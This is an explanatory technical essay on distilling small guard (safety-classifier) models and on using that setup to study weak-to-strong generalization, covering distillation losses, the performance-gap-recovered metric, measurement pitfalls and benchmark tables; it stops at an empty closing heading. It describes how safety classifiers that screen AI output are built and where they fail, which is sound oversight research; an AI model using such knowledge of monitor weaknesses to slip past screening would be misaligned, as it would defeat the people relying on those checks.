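# Guard-model distillation as a test bed for weak-to-strong generalization

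## Guard models, distillation and weak-to-strong generalization

A guard model is a classifier that detects whether a prompt or a model's reply breaks a content policy. Companies that run chatbots and online platforms use guard models alongside their main systems to block forbidden content. Since the guard may have to check every message, they want it to be small and fast. A common way to get a small guard is distillation, in which a large model (the teacher) labels a body of text and a smaller model (the student) trains on those labels until its outputs resemble the teacher's.

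Weak-to-strong generalization reverses these roles: a stronger student trains only on a weaker supervisor's labels and still outperforms that supervisor. AI safety researchers care about the effect because people may have to supervise systems more capable than themselves, and a weak model supervising a strong one is a version of that problem they can already study experimentally. The training step is almost identical in guard distillation, which is cheap and common. This makes guard distillation an attractive source of evidence about weak-to-strong generalization, but the similarity also makes that evidence easy to misread.

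### What goes into a guard and what comes out

A guard has two related tasks, which *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) treats separately. In prompt moderation, the guard judges whether the user's request is unsafe. In response moderation, it judges whether the model's reply is unsafe given the prompt. It needs both texts for the second task because a reply such as "two tablets are enough" is harmless after one question and dangerous after another.

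Guards in Meta's Llama Guard family answer in text, with either "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories of harm (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, 2024). Other guards return numbers. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) gives each of seven harm categories a probability and its own threshold (0.5 by default), and counts a prompt as safe when every probability is below its threshold. The thresholds set the guard's operating point, and lowering them catches more harm but also blocks more innocent messages.

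A guard can get its policy in two ways. A developer can supply the written policy along with the content, as with the open models in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which reason about whether the content violates it. A traditional safety classifier isn't given the policy and has to infer the rules from examples labeled safe or unsafe. Most small distilled guards work this way, so if the teacher misapplies a clause of the policy, the student has no policy text to correct the mistake with.

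Cost is the main reason for wanting a small guard. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* that checking every post with a large reasoning model is often too slow and expensive for a big platform. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that safety reasoning had used as much as 16% of total compute in some of its recent launches. In domains such as biology and self-harm, the company runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only the content they flag to the reasoning model.

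Memory limits the size of guard models on phones. A current phone has 6 to 12 gigabytes, of which one app may use only a small part. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) conclude in *HarmAug* that a guard with 7 billion parameters does not fit even after 8-bit compression. Developers also call guards repeatedly during red-teaming, the search for prompts that elicit harmful replies from a model, and using a smaller guard halved the running time. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) built a guard with 0.3 billion parameters to compete with models of 7 to 27 billion.

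### From a written policy to a deployed guard

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) describes the basic pipeline. Policy experts write a policy and label a small "golden set" of examples by hand. GPT-4 reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasons, clarify the policy's wording and try again. Once they are satisfied, GPT-4 can label text in bulk, and they can use its labels to fine-tune a much smaller model that moderates content at scale.

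Comparison with expert labels deserves more weight than it often gets. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) requires the combination of model and prompt to reach a minimum quality on an expert-labeled set before its labels are used, and repeats the test on fresh sets to detect drift. The paper uses these labels to estimate how common violations are. A distillation project needs the same check, perhaps more urgently, because it trains another model on the labels, including their errors.

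Cruz Filho and colleagues document a complete distillation run. They gathered roughly 97,000 prompts from public datasets and tested several candidate teachers on a benchmark with gold labels, which are treated as correct and produced without the teacher. Llama Guard 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter guard from Meta, scored best, so they chose it as the teacher. It labeled the whole corpus in about 7.9 hours on a development graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory.

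The team then corrected two kinds of error it had noticed in the teacher's labels. The teacher tended to miss personal data, so the team added that category to 1,711 synthetic records that contained only personal data. The teacher also marked as safe some prompts from two attack collections whose prompts are harmful by construction. For these prompts, the team consulted a smaller guard, then the original source's labels, and dropped 90 prompts if neither source resolved the label. The students therefore did not learn from the teacher's labels alone, which is easy to overlook in published guard results and matters when a student later disagrees with its teacher.

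The students ranged from networks with about 4 million parameters to a small language model with half a billion. All were tested on the same 6,361 prompts, whose labels did not come from the teacher, so the scores measure correctness rather than agreement with the teacher. The half-billion-parameter student blocked 70.8% of the harmful prompts, compared with 73.6% for the teacher. It raised false alarms on 3.8% of the harmless ones, compared with 4.8% for the teacher, though the confidence intervals for the two false-alarm rates overlap. Another student, a compact text encoder, answered in about 24 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, where guards of the usual size take seconds.

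The last step is to deploy the student to users. Few companies publish this step for harm detection, but *MatchLM2Lite* (2026) describes it for a neighboring task, detecting copied videos on a short-video platform. In a two-week randomized test on 10% of the traffic, the distilled model lowered the rate of views going to copied videos by 2.5% without a significant change in how long people stayed. The platform then deployed it to all users.

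### The distillation loss

Distillation goes back to *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which aimed to replace a large model, or an ensemble of models, with a small one that takes less compute to run. The small model is trained on the probabilities the large one assigns, not only on its final answers. For a guard model, a final answer is a hard label, 1 if the text is harmful and 0 if it is not, while a probability is a soft label, such as a 0.70 probability that the text is harmful.

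With many classes, soft labels carry a good deal of extra information. An image classifier that recognizes a BMW gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot", and the student can learn from the ratio between them which classes the teacher treats as similar. Hinton and colleagues tested this by removing every example of the digit 3 from the student's training data. The student still recognized 98.6% of the threes in the test set after they adjusted its bias for that class. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher assigned to images of other digits.

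A guard that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" has just one wrong answer for each text, so it has no ranking of wrong answers to pass on. Its soft labels add only the teacher's confidence, which is still useful. Suppose the teacher scores two texts at 0.55 and 0.99. As hard labels, both become 1, and training pushes the student toward certainty on both. With soft labels, the loss is lowest when the student reproduces 0.55 and 0.99. If the teacher is wrong about the first text, the hard label trains the student toward certainty in the wrong answer, while the soft label trains it to favor that answer only slightly.

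Lee and colleagues write the objective for guards as a weighted sum of two terms, averaged over the training examples:

L = (1 − λ) · KL(p ‖ q) + λ · CE(c, q)

Here p is the teacher's probability distribution over "harmful" and "harmless" for a given prompt and reply, q is the student's, and c is a label of 0 or 1. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they match. The second term is the cross-entropy on the label, −log q(c), which is small when the student gives the labeled class a high probability. (The paper omits the minus sign.) The weight λ ranges from 0, where the student learns only from the teacher's probabilities, to 1, where it learns only from the labels.

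Hinton and colleagues also added a temperature, T. A network computes a raw score for each class, divides the scores by T, and converts them into probabilities. A higher T makes the probabilities softer, meaning closer to equal. If the score for "harmful" is 4 points higher than the score for "harmless", the teacher's probability for "harmful" is 0.98 at T = 1 and 0.73 at T = 4. The teacher and student use the same high temperature during training, and the student returns to T = 1 afterwards.

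The result of such a run is hard to interpret without knowing where the label c came from. *HarmAug* takes c from a public dataset for existing examples, and gets it for synthetic examples by applying a threshold to the teacher's probability. On synthetic examples, both the probability and the label the student learns from therefore come from the teacher. Labels from elsewhere are a second source of supervision, and if a student trained on them scores above the teacher, they may be the reason.

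### Plain compression: Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4

Meta's Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 is a clear case of distillation used only to shrink a model. Fedorov and colleagues started with Llama 3.2 1B, a general language model, cut it from 16 layers to 12, and narrowed the remaining layers, leaving 1.12 billion parameters. They stored each weight in 4 bits and reduced the output layer from some 128,000 possible tokens to the 20 needed for a guard's verdicts. The resulting model takes up 440 megabytes, about a seventh of the size of the uncompressed Llama Guard 3-1B, and runs on an ordinary Android phone.

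Cuts of this sort damage a model, and distillation was meant to repair the damage. The student was trained to match the output of an 8-billion-parameter guard, which is called Llama Guard 2-8B in the paper's introduction and Llama Guard 3-8B in its methods section. Distillation raised F1 on Meta's internal test data by 1.3 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning of the same compressed model. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful texts that the guard flags. The table gives F1 first and then the false positive rate, the share of harmless texts flagged by mistake.

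| Language | Llama Guard 3-8B | Llama Guard 3-1B | Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 | GPT-4, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.939 / 0.040 | 0.899 / 0.090 | 0.904 / 0.084 | 0.805 / 0.152 |
| French | 0.943 / 0.036 | 0.939 / 0.012 | 0.873 / 0.072 | 0.795 / 0.157 |
| German | 0.877 / 0.032 | 0.851 / 0.060 | 0.847 / 0.135 | 0.691 / 0.123 |
| Italian | 0.873 / 0.038 | 0.897 / 0.111 | 0.897 / 0.111 | 0.753 / 0.200 |
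| Spanish | 0.875 / 0.023 | 0.840 / 0.084 | 0.855 / 0.084 | 0.711 / 0.169 |
| Portuguese | 0.860 / 0.060 | 0.798 / 0.108 | 0.844 / 0.112 | 0.738 / 0.207 |
| Hindi | 0.871 / 0.050 | 0.815 / 0.088 | 0.782 / 0.104 | 0.709 / 0.206 |
| Vietnamese | 0.890 / 0.034 | 0.819 / 0.099 | 0.825 / 0.130 | 0.741 / 0.148 |
| Indonesian | 0.915 / 0.048 | 0.875 / 0.083 | 0.833 / 0.121 | 0.787 / 0.169 |

In English, the compressed guard scores half a point higher than the uncompressed 1B model. The paper claims equal or better F1 in five of the eight other languages, but the scores support this in only four, and the false positive rate doesn't improve in any of the eight. Compared with the 8B guard, the compressed guard has a lower F1 in every language except Italian and a higher false positive rate in every language. These results are still good for a 440 MB model.

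GPT-4 has the lowest F1 in every language, though it was by far the more capable general model. It worked from a prompt, without tuning on Meta's policy or data, and familiarity with both helps on the test. General capability is therefore a poor guide to which of two models is the stronger guard.

### The 2023 weak-to-strong experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put the weaker model in the teacher's place on purpose. They worked at OpenAI with a series of base models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. Newer systems have long since overtaken all of these models, but the design is still the standard one. It consists of three training runs:

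1. A small pretrained model trains on gold labels. This is the weak supervisor, or teacher. It then predicts labels for examples it has not seen.
2. A large pretrained model, the student, trains on those predictions and never sees a gold label.
3. The same large model trains on gold labels instead. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of what the student could do with proper supervision.

On the language tasks the teacher trained on one half of each dataset and labeled the other half, and its labels were soft. All three models then took a test with gold labels. Burns and colleagues summarized the outcome in one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

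PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher classifies 62% of the test examples correctly, the student 76% and the ceiling model 90%. The student has closed 14 of the 28 points between the teacher and the ceiling, so PGR is 14/28 = 0.5. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its teacher and 1 if it reaches the ceiling.

Burns and colleagues argue that a student trained to copy its teacher can still score above 0 because the student, a strong pretrained model, already represents the task well. In their account, the weak labels elicit this ability rather than teach the model anything new. They only need to indicate which of the many things it has learned is wanted, and the student can then handle the rest, including cases the teacher gets wrong.

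The experiments covered 22 language classification datasets, chess puzzles and reward modeling, where a model has to predict which of two chatbot replies a human rater preferred. On the language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a supervisor about as capable as GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap. On the chess puzzles, PGR could exceed 40% when the two models were neighboring sizes, but it fell close to zero with the smallest supervisors. On reward modeling, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. Reward modeling is probably the closest of the three tasks to a guard's work, since the right answer depends on what particular raters wanted.

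A modified loss did much better on the language tasks. Plain training rewards the student for copying the teacher's mistakes along with everything else, and Burns and colleagues measured that it does copy some. They therefore added a confidence term:

L = (1 − α) · CE(student, weak label) + α · CE(student, student's own rounded prediction)

The second part of the loss, the confidence term, rewards the student for confident predictions even where they contradict the weak label. Its weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students. With this loss, a GPT-4 student trained with a GPT-2-level supervisor recovered nearly 80% of the gap. The size of the improvement depends on which baseline is used, because the paper gives about half in its summary but a median of about 25% for the most extreme pairing of models. The confidence term slightly hurt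 performance for small students.

The confidence loss may suit guard models poorly because of how it rounds predictions. It moves the cutoff so that exactly half of each batch counts as positive, which suits datasets that the experimenters had roughly balanced beforehand. Burns and colleagues got negative results from related confidence losses on highly imbalanced data. Guard data tend to be imbalanced. For example, 68% of the prompts in the corpus of Cruz Filho and colleagues were safe.

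"Weak-to-Strong Generalization", the paper that introduced the setup, expressed the hope that further progress would yield superhuman reward models or safety classifiers, which could then help to align superhuman systems. It also listed several ways its setup differs from that future problem.

### The same training step with the strengths reversed

In both setups a student adjusts its probabilities toward those of another model, but the teacher's performance sits at opposite ends of the scale used to measure success. Hinton and colleagues distilled ten speech-recognition models into one. A single model trained in the ordinary way classified 58.9% of audio frames correctly, the ensemble 61.1% and the distilled model 60.8%, so the distilled model kept more than 80% of the ensemble's advantage. That calculation puts the teacher at the top of the scale, where the best possible result for a student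 is to lose little, while PGR puts the teacher at the bottom.

Mixing up the two scales produces meaningless results. If the 1.3 points Fedorov and colleagues gained from distillation hold on their English test, their ordinary fine-tuning run would score about 0.891, compared with 0.904 for the distilled student and 0.939 for the 8B teacher. With the fine-tuning run as the ceiling, PGR is (0.904 − 0.939) / (0.891 − 0.939), or roughly 0.73. This would normally mean that the student had recovered nearly three quarters of the gap, but here the student is worse than its teacher. PGR has its intended meaning only when the ceiling is above the teacher, and there is no reason to assume this in ordinary guard distillation.

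The explanation Burns and colleagues offer also requires the student to have latent knowledge. A half-billion-parameter guard has much less of it than the 8-billion-parameter model that labels its data. If the guard still beats its teacher on some test, the cause must be something other than superior knowledge, and the same cause may inflate results in experiments where the student is stronger. The question is then which results hold in both setups and which depend on the student being the stronger model.

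## Measuring the teacher, the student and the student's ceiling

Measuring weak-to-strong generalization requires three scores: the teacher's, the score of a student trained on the teacher's labels, and the student's ceiling, which is the score of the same model trained on gold labels instead. All three must come from the same test, with labels produced without the teacher.

### Gold labels produced without the teacher

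Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts and the teacher judges 800 of them correctly. A student trained on its labels corrects 60 of the teacher's mistakes and adds 20 of its own. Against gold labels, the student scores 84% and the teacher 80%. If the teacher's verdicts serve as the answer key instead, the teacher scores 100% and the student 92%, because all 80 disagreements count against the student, including the 60 where it was right. A student scored this way can at best tie with its teacher, and it would have to copy all of the teacher's mistakes to do so.

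Independent labels don't fully solve the problem if the teacher, or a related model, wrote the test prompts. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers that screen prompts and replies. In the first run, a small Mistral model came out well ahead, detecting about 97% of the harmful prompts, but an uncensored Mistral model had written the synthetic part of the test. After the researchers paraphrased those 380 prompts with a model from outside the comparison, the small model's detection rate fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. A teacher tested on text from its own model family could get the same kind of advantage over its student.

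The choice of texts can also bias a test. For *ShieldGemma* (2024), which describes a family of guards from Google, three human raters labeled each example by majority vote. Most of the examples were ones an earlier Gemma model had been unsure about. Selecting examples this way saves labeling effort, but it fills the test with texts that are hard for Gemma models in particular.

Gold labels also become less independent when an experimenter uses them to make a choice. Cruz Filho and colleagues compared their teacher with its students on the same gold benchmark they had used to pick the teacher. The top scorer in such a selection usually owes part of its lead to luck, so the teacher's score is probably slightly inflated. Using gold labels to choose when to stop training distorts the results more. On the language tasks of Burns and colleagues, picking the student's checkpoint by its gold test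 accuracy gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than picking the checkpoint on the weak labels, which is the legitimate method.

A guard experiment needs three separate sets of gold labels: one for choosing the teacher and the thresholds, one for training the ceiling model, and one for the final test. Related texts should be in the same set. Burns and colleagues grouped examples that shared a question or a premise, and a guard experiment would group prompts built from the same attack template. The final test also needs many harmless prompts. Waibl and colleagues point out that a guard that raises no false alarms on 300 harmless prompts could still have an actual false-alarm rate of 1.3%.

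### The training runs

Once the texts are labeled, the training runs can follow the 2023 experiment. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same design and PGR formula, so results remain comparable across papers. One copy of the student learns from the teacher's labels and another learns from gold labels. Both should start from the same pretrained model and train on the same texts. If the first copy trains on 97,000 teacher-labeled prompts and the second on 5,000 gold-labeled ones, the second copy's score understates the student's ceiling, and PGR comes out too high.

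The gold-label run is the most expensive because people have to label training data as well as test data, but the cost need not be prohibitive. The ShieldGemma team trained its models on about 10,500 human-labeled examples, not counting added variants that swapped one identity group for another.

When gold labels are scarce, it is worth also training the strong model directly on the few available. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) compares this model with the student trained on weak labels by taking the ratio of their excess risks, where excess risk is error beyond the lowest achievable. If the directly trained model has the lower excess risk, the teacher's labels were unnecessary. Guard developers usually have a small expert-labeled set already, because they need one to check the teacher, so this comparison takes little extra work.

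A prompted teacher's score also depends on the prompt. Waibl and colleagues tried a one-line instruction and two longer ones on four general models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached an accuracy of 0.745 with the short prompt and 0.845 with either longer one, while GPT-5.2 fell from 0.939 to 0.861 with one of the longer prompts. A student can therefore be more accurate than the labels produced with a poor prompt but less accurate than its teacher would be with a better one. PGR should use the score of the labels the student trained on. Claiming that the student is the better guard also requires comparing it with the teacher using its best prompt.

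### Three meanings of "stronger"

Weak-to-strong generalization requires a student stronger than its teacher, and "stronger" can mean having more parameters, scoring higher before training, or having a higher ceiling. In the 2023 experiment the student was larger and had the higher ceiling, so the distinction hardly mattered. In guard distillation, a student can be much smaller than its teacher and score lower before training but still have the higher ceiling, which is the only one of the three that PGR depends on.

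ShieldGemma's smallest guard has 2 billion parameters and was trained on the raters' majority labels, so its score is a reasonable estimate of a 2-billion-parameter model's ceiling on that task. The team also tested GPT-4, a far larger general model, with the policy in its prompt but no training on the data. Both were scored by AU-PRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes performance over all thresholds. The small guard scored 0.887 on prompts and 0.802 on replies, while GPT-4 scored 0.847 and 0.749.

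Suppose GPT-4 had labeled the training prompts, and a 2-billion-parameter student trained on those labels had scored 0.867. PGR would be (0.867 − 0.847) / (0.887 − 0.847), or 0.5, for a student far smaller than its teacher. The formula would be working as intended, because the ceiling is above the teacher. But the result would mean something different from a PGR of 0.5 in the 2023 experiment, where the ceiling reflected what a large model had learned in pretraining. In this case, much of the gap between GPT-4 and the ceiling probably comes from the 10,500 training labels, which followed the same policy and rating procedure as the test. *ShieldGemma* notes that the comparison is unfavorable to GPT-4 for a similar reason.

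A ceiling also depends on the policy and the kind of text, so a ceiling measured on one benchmark may not hold on another. In the BELLS-O comparison, the same 2-billion-parameter guard detected only 18.3% of harmful prompts, the lowest rate of the 24 systems tested on prompts, and raised no false alarms. It caught none of the prompts about hacking or invading people's privacy, which its policy doesn't cover, but it also caught only 3% of the hate speech, which its policy does cover. This looks more like a threshold set too high, or a mismatch in how the benchmark queried the guard, than a lack of ability.

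### Why PGR means little when the gap is small

PGR divides by the gap between the teacher and the ceiling, so small errors in the scores become large errors in PGR when that gap is narrow. Take an invented case in which the teacher scores 0.80, the student 0.81 and the ceiling model 0.82. PGR is 0.5. Suppose each score could be off by 0.01 in either direction:

- If the teacher's true score is 0.81 and the student's is 0.80, PGR is −1.
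- If the student's true score is 0.82 and the ceiling is 0.81, PGR is 2.
- If the teacher and the ceiling are both at 0.81, the gap is zero and PGR is undefined.

The same errors matter far less when the gap is wide. With scores of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, PGR is again 0.5, and errors of 0.01 in each score can only move it to between 0.40 and 0.60.

A standard approximation gives the general rule. Let G be the ceiling minus the teacher's score, and let σ_t, σ_s and σ_c be the standard errors of the teacher, the student and the ceiling. If the three errors are independent, then

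SE(PGR) ≈ (1/G) · √(σ_s² + (1 − PGR)² · σ_t² + PGR² · σ_c²)

If each score has a standard error of 0.01 and the PGR is 0.5, the approximate standard error of the PGR is 0.06 when the gap between teacher and ceiling is 0.20, and 0.61 when the gap is 0.02. The 0.61 figure understates the uncertainty, because the approximation breaks down when the measured gap could be zero. A true gap of 0.02 would be measured as zero or negative in about 8% of repeated experiments.

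Published PGR values look much more precise when the gap is wide. In one text-classification experiment in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), the student's accuracy was 0.775 ± 0.009 and its PGR was 0.421 ± 0.042. The ceiling was 0.898, which implies a gap of about 0.21 between teacher and ceiling. The reported error in PGR is the student's error divided by this gap, so it leaves out uncertainty in the teacher and the ceiling. With a gap of 0.02, the same student error would have given a PGR error of 0.45.

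Averaging PGRs over datasets can make things worse. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), which uses its own version of PGR, warns that the values are noisy and can become arbitrarily large when the two reference scores are close. It therefore averages the scores first and then computes the ratio. Suppose a student recovers 0.10 of a 0.20 gap on one dataset, and beats its teacher by 0.03 on another where the gap is only 0.01. The PGRs are 0.5 and 3, and their mean of 1.75 suggests that the student went far beyond its ceiling. Averaging the scores first gives 0.13 / 0.21, or about 0.62.

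When the gap is narrow, it is better to report the three scores themselves and test whether the student differs from the teacher. The test should be paired, meaning that it compares them on the texts where they disagree. In the BELLS-O results, for example, PolyGuard-Qwen, a guard model, and Ministral 3B, a general model, each detected 92.9% of harmful prompts, two points below the leading guard. The leader caught 34 prompts that PolyGuard-Qwen missed and missed 12 that PolyGuard-Qwen caught, a significant difference after correction for ten comparisons. Against Ministral the counts were 46 and 25, and the difference was not significant. A student that has learned to imitate its teacher will agree with it on most texts, so a paired test can often detect a difference that two separate confidence intervals would not show.

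### How much guard scores rise with size

Two published guard families suggest that, for English, larger guards do not have much higher ceilings and that choosing a large student is therefore a poor way to get a wide gap. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes guards from Alibaba's Qwen team with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the ShieldGemma guards have 2, 9 and 27 billion. The table gives average F1 for Qwen3Guard and AU-PRC for ShieldGemma, so scores are comparable only within a row.

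| Family and test | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma, own test, prompts | 0.887 | 0.894 | 0.883 |
| ShieldGemma, own test, replies | 0.802 | 0.817 | 0.806 |
| ShieldGemma, OpenAI Moderation dataset | 0.887 | 0.907 | 0.886 |
| ShieldGemma, ToxicChat dataset | 0.778 | 0.782 | 0.811 |
| Qwen3Guard, English prompts | 0.881 | 0.893 | 0.900 |
| Qwen3Guard, English replies | 0.820 | 0.837 | 0.839 |
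| Qwen3Guard, Chinese prompts | 0.808 | 0.846 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3Guard, Chinese replies | 0.849 | 0.873 | 0.871 |
| Qwen3Guard, multilingual prompts | 0.748 | 0.816 | 0.850 |
| Qwen3Guard, multilingual replies | 0.742 | 0.781 | 0.776 |

The largest ShieldGemma guard has more than 13 times as many parameters as the smallest, yet scores lower on two of the four tests. Qwen3Guard gains about two points in English from a similar increase in size. It gains ten on multilingual prompts, so those are more likely to provide the wide score gap between small and large models that some experiments need.

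ShieldGemma's scores come from training on human labels, so they suggest that the ceiling rises little with size on English text. Qwen3Guard's scores, by contrast, are mostly those of students, because the Qwen team had much larger models, including one with 235 billion parameters, vote on the labels for its unlabeled data, and then used a 32-billion-parameter teacher to correct labeling errors. Qwen3Guard's three sizes may score alike partly because they learned from the same labels.

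A guard's operating point often affects its score more than its size does. Qwen3Guard labels texts "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". Its strict mode counts controversial texts as unsafe, and its loose mode counts them as safe. On the Aegis dataset, which has a strict policy, the 0.6-billion-parameter guard has an F1 of 90.8 in strict mode and 76.9 in loose mode. On the more permissive OpenAI Moderation dataset, loose mode does better, with 77.6 against 66.5 in strict mode. The 8-billion-parameter guard's scores differ from these by less than four points in the same mode. The averages in the table use the better mode for each benchmark, which gives Qwen3Guard an advantage over guards with a single mode.

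Waibl and colleagues found the same pattern on their own test prompts. In strict mode, the 8-billion-parameter guard detected 94.9% of harmful prompts with a false-alarm rate of 0%, and the 0.6-billion-parameter guard detected 92.7% with a false-alarm rate of 0.7%. In loose mode, detection dropped to 82.3% for the larger guard and 80.6% for the smaller one. The smaller guard in strict mode also detected more harmful prompts than GPT-5.2, which detected 89.5% with the one-line instruction.

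The results were different for disguised requests, or jailbreaks. Waibl and colleagues compared six pairs of general models, each with one model that was larger or newer than the other. That model raised fewer false alarms in five of the pairs, and in three of those five it also caught fewer attacks. Both rates are needed to tell a real improvement from a greater reluctance to block. GPT-5.4 detected 86.4% of attacks with 12.5% false alarms, and GPT-5.2 detected 90.5% with 15.9%. The gap between detection and false alarms is about 74 points for GPT-5.4 and 75 for GPT-5.2, so the newer model was mainly less ready to block. Ministral 14B did improve on Ministral 3B, because its detection rate was 6 points lower but its false-alarm rate was almost 20 points lower.

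### A complete distillation run

The experiment by Cruz Filho and colleagues is a good test of these rules because its tables are unusually complete. They trained six students on labels from Llama Guard 3 8B. The simplest is a logistic regression on counts of words and short character sequences. The others are two shallow networks with about 4 million parameters each, two compact text encoders (MiniLM and DistilBERT), and a language model with half a billion parameters.

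The reference slice of the test contains 1,176 prompts from AILuminate, a public safety benchmark. The score is macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the seven harm categories. A separate set of 600 harmless prompts measures false alarms. Brackets give 95% intervals.

| Model | Parameters | Macro-F1, reference slice | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 8 billion | 0.556 [0.524, 0.586] | 0.048 [0.032, 0.065] |
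| Word-count baseline | not applicable | 0.529 [0.499, 0.553] | 0.252 [0.217, 0.285] |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 0.503 [0.472, 0.535] | 0.038 [0.023, 0.053] |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 0.500 [0.468, 0.529] | 0.103 [0.080, 0.128] |
| MiniLM | 22 million | 0.499 [0.468, 0.527] | 0.207 [0.175, 0.238] |
| TextCNN | about 4 million | 0.451 [0.420, 0.479] | 0.208 [0.177, 0.245] |
| BiLSTM | about 4 million | 0.439 [0.409, 0.468] | 0.203 [0.172, 0.240] |

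The word-count baseline surprisingly comes second, ahead of a language model, partly because every prompt in the reference slice is harmful. A guard loses points there for missing a harm or naming the wrong category, but never for flagging a harmless prompt. The baseline flags a quarter of the harmless prompts, which would make it unusable in practice.

The same problem affects the one slice where a student seems to beat the teacher. On 3,000 adversarial prompts, DistilBERT scored 0.618 [0.594, 0.641] and the teacher 0.588 [0.566, 0.610]. Cruz Filho and colleagues conclude from the overlapping intervals that DistilBERT only matches the teachers. This is cautious, because both models were scored on the same prompts and a paired comparison might well find a significant difference. But this slice also contains only harmful prompts, and DistilBERT flags harmless prompts about twice as often as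 the teacher does, so even a significant difference would not show that DistilBERT is the better guard.

### Gains that are shifts of operating point

The next table merges the seven categories into one decision, block or pass, to make the comparison clearer. It covers all 5,761 harmful and 600 harmless prompts. The last column is recall minus the false-alarm rate, so a guard that blocks at random would score zero.

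| Model | Recall | False-alarm rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.708 | 0.038 | 0.670 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 0.736 | 0.048 | 0.688 |
| DistilBERT | 0.771 | 0.103 | 0.668 |

Each student does better than the teacher on one measure and worse on the other. The teacher has the largest difference between the two rates, but its lead of about 0.02 is within sampling error with only 600 harmless prompts, so the three guards may be equally good.

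These results look like those of a single guard at three thresholds. Recall rises by 2.8 points for each extra point of false alarms between the half-billion-parameter student and the teacher, but by only 0.6 points between the teacher and DistilBERT. Gradually lowering one guard's threshold produces the same diminishing return, because the guard catches the obvious cases first. The results can therefore be explained without either student being better than the teacher at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

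Cruz Filho and colleagues nevertheless say the small models win on false alarms. For the half-billion-parameter student, their intervals support this only against Llama Guard 3 1B, which flagged 11.5% of the harmless prompts but was only a backup labeler. The student's interval overlaps with the teacher's. The teacher's rate is also less stable than the comparison suggests. The paper reports it as 6.8% in the run used to select the teacher and 4.8% in the final results, a difference twice as large as the one between teacher and student.

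A fair comparison would adjust the student's threshold until its false-alarm rate equals the teacher's, and then compare recall. Cruz Filho and colleagues left every threshold at 0.5 because their development data contained no harmless prompts, so tuning on it would have lowered the thresholds without any penalty for false alarms. A new experiment can avoid this by setting aside harmless prompts for tuning. A teacher that answers in words can have a threshold too. The ShieldGemma team obtained one for GPT-4 by converting the log probability of its first output token into a probability of violation.

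### What the ablations and the missing run leave open

Cruz Filho and colleagues also removed parts of their recipe one at a time, using TextCNN, one of the two smallest networks. Only rebalancing the loss clearly mattered. Because harmful categories are rare in the training data, the recipe multiplies the loss on positive examples by a weight equal to the square root of the ratio of negative to positive examples, capped at 12. Without this weight, macro-F1 on the reference slice fell from 0.422 to 0.251 and recall from 0.487 to 0.260. False alarms also fell, from 0.167 to 0.090.

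This may be another shift of operating point. If a share π of similar texts belongs to a category, the weighted loss is lowest when the student outputs wπ / (wπ + 1 − π), which exceeds 0.5 whenever π exceeds 1 / (1 + w). Self-harm has about 1,300 examples in the corpus, which gives a weight w of about 8.6. A student that fits the data perfectly would therefore flag a text as self-harm once π passes roughly 0.10. Lowering the threshold of an unweighted student to 0.10 would have the same effect. Real networks do not fit perfectly, so rebalancing may also improve what they learn, but the ablation cannot show whether it does because it did not include the unweighted network at a lower threshold.

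The corrections to the teacher's labels had no clear effect. Removing them raised macro-F1 by 0.021 on the reference slice and lowered it by 0.013 on the adversarial one, with a single training run for each version. The main comparison lists TextCNN at 0.451 instead of 0.422, a gap larger than either change. A claim about weak supervision should still use the version trained without the corrections.

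PGR cannot be computed for this experiment because no student was trained on gold labels. Cruz Filho and colleagues call the teacher a ceiling, but they mean that students inherit its blind spots. The half-billion-parameter student scored 0.503 and the teacher 0.556. If the student's own ceiling is above the teacher's score, its PGR is negative, and if it is below, the experiment is ordinary compression. The public datasets came with labels, which the team mapped to the seven categories and used mainly to check the teacher. Training one more student on those labels would have given an approximate ceiling, though only as good as the original labels and the mapping.

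The missing run also weakens one of the paper's main conclusions. Every model did badly on the "harmful advice" category, with an F1 of around 0.20 on the full benchmark. Cruz Filho and colleagues attribute this to the category's definition, since models of very different sizes failed in the same way. But all the students learned the category from the same teacher, which fails at it too. If a student trained on gold labels also failed, the definition would be the likely cause, and if it succeeded, the cause would be the teacher's labels.

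## Explaining a small student that scores above its teacher

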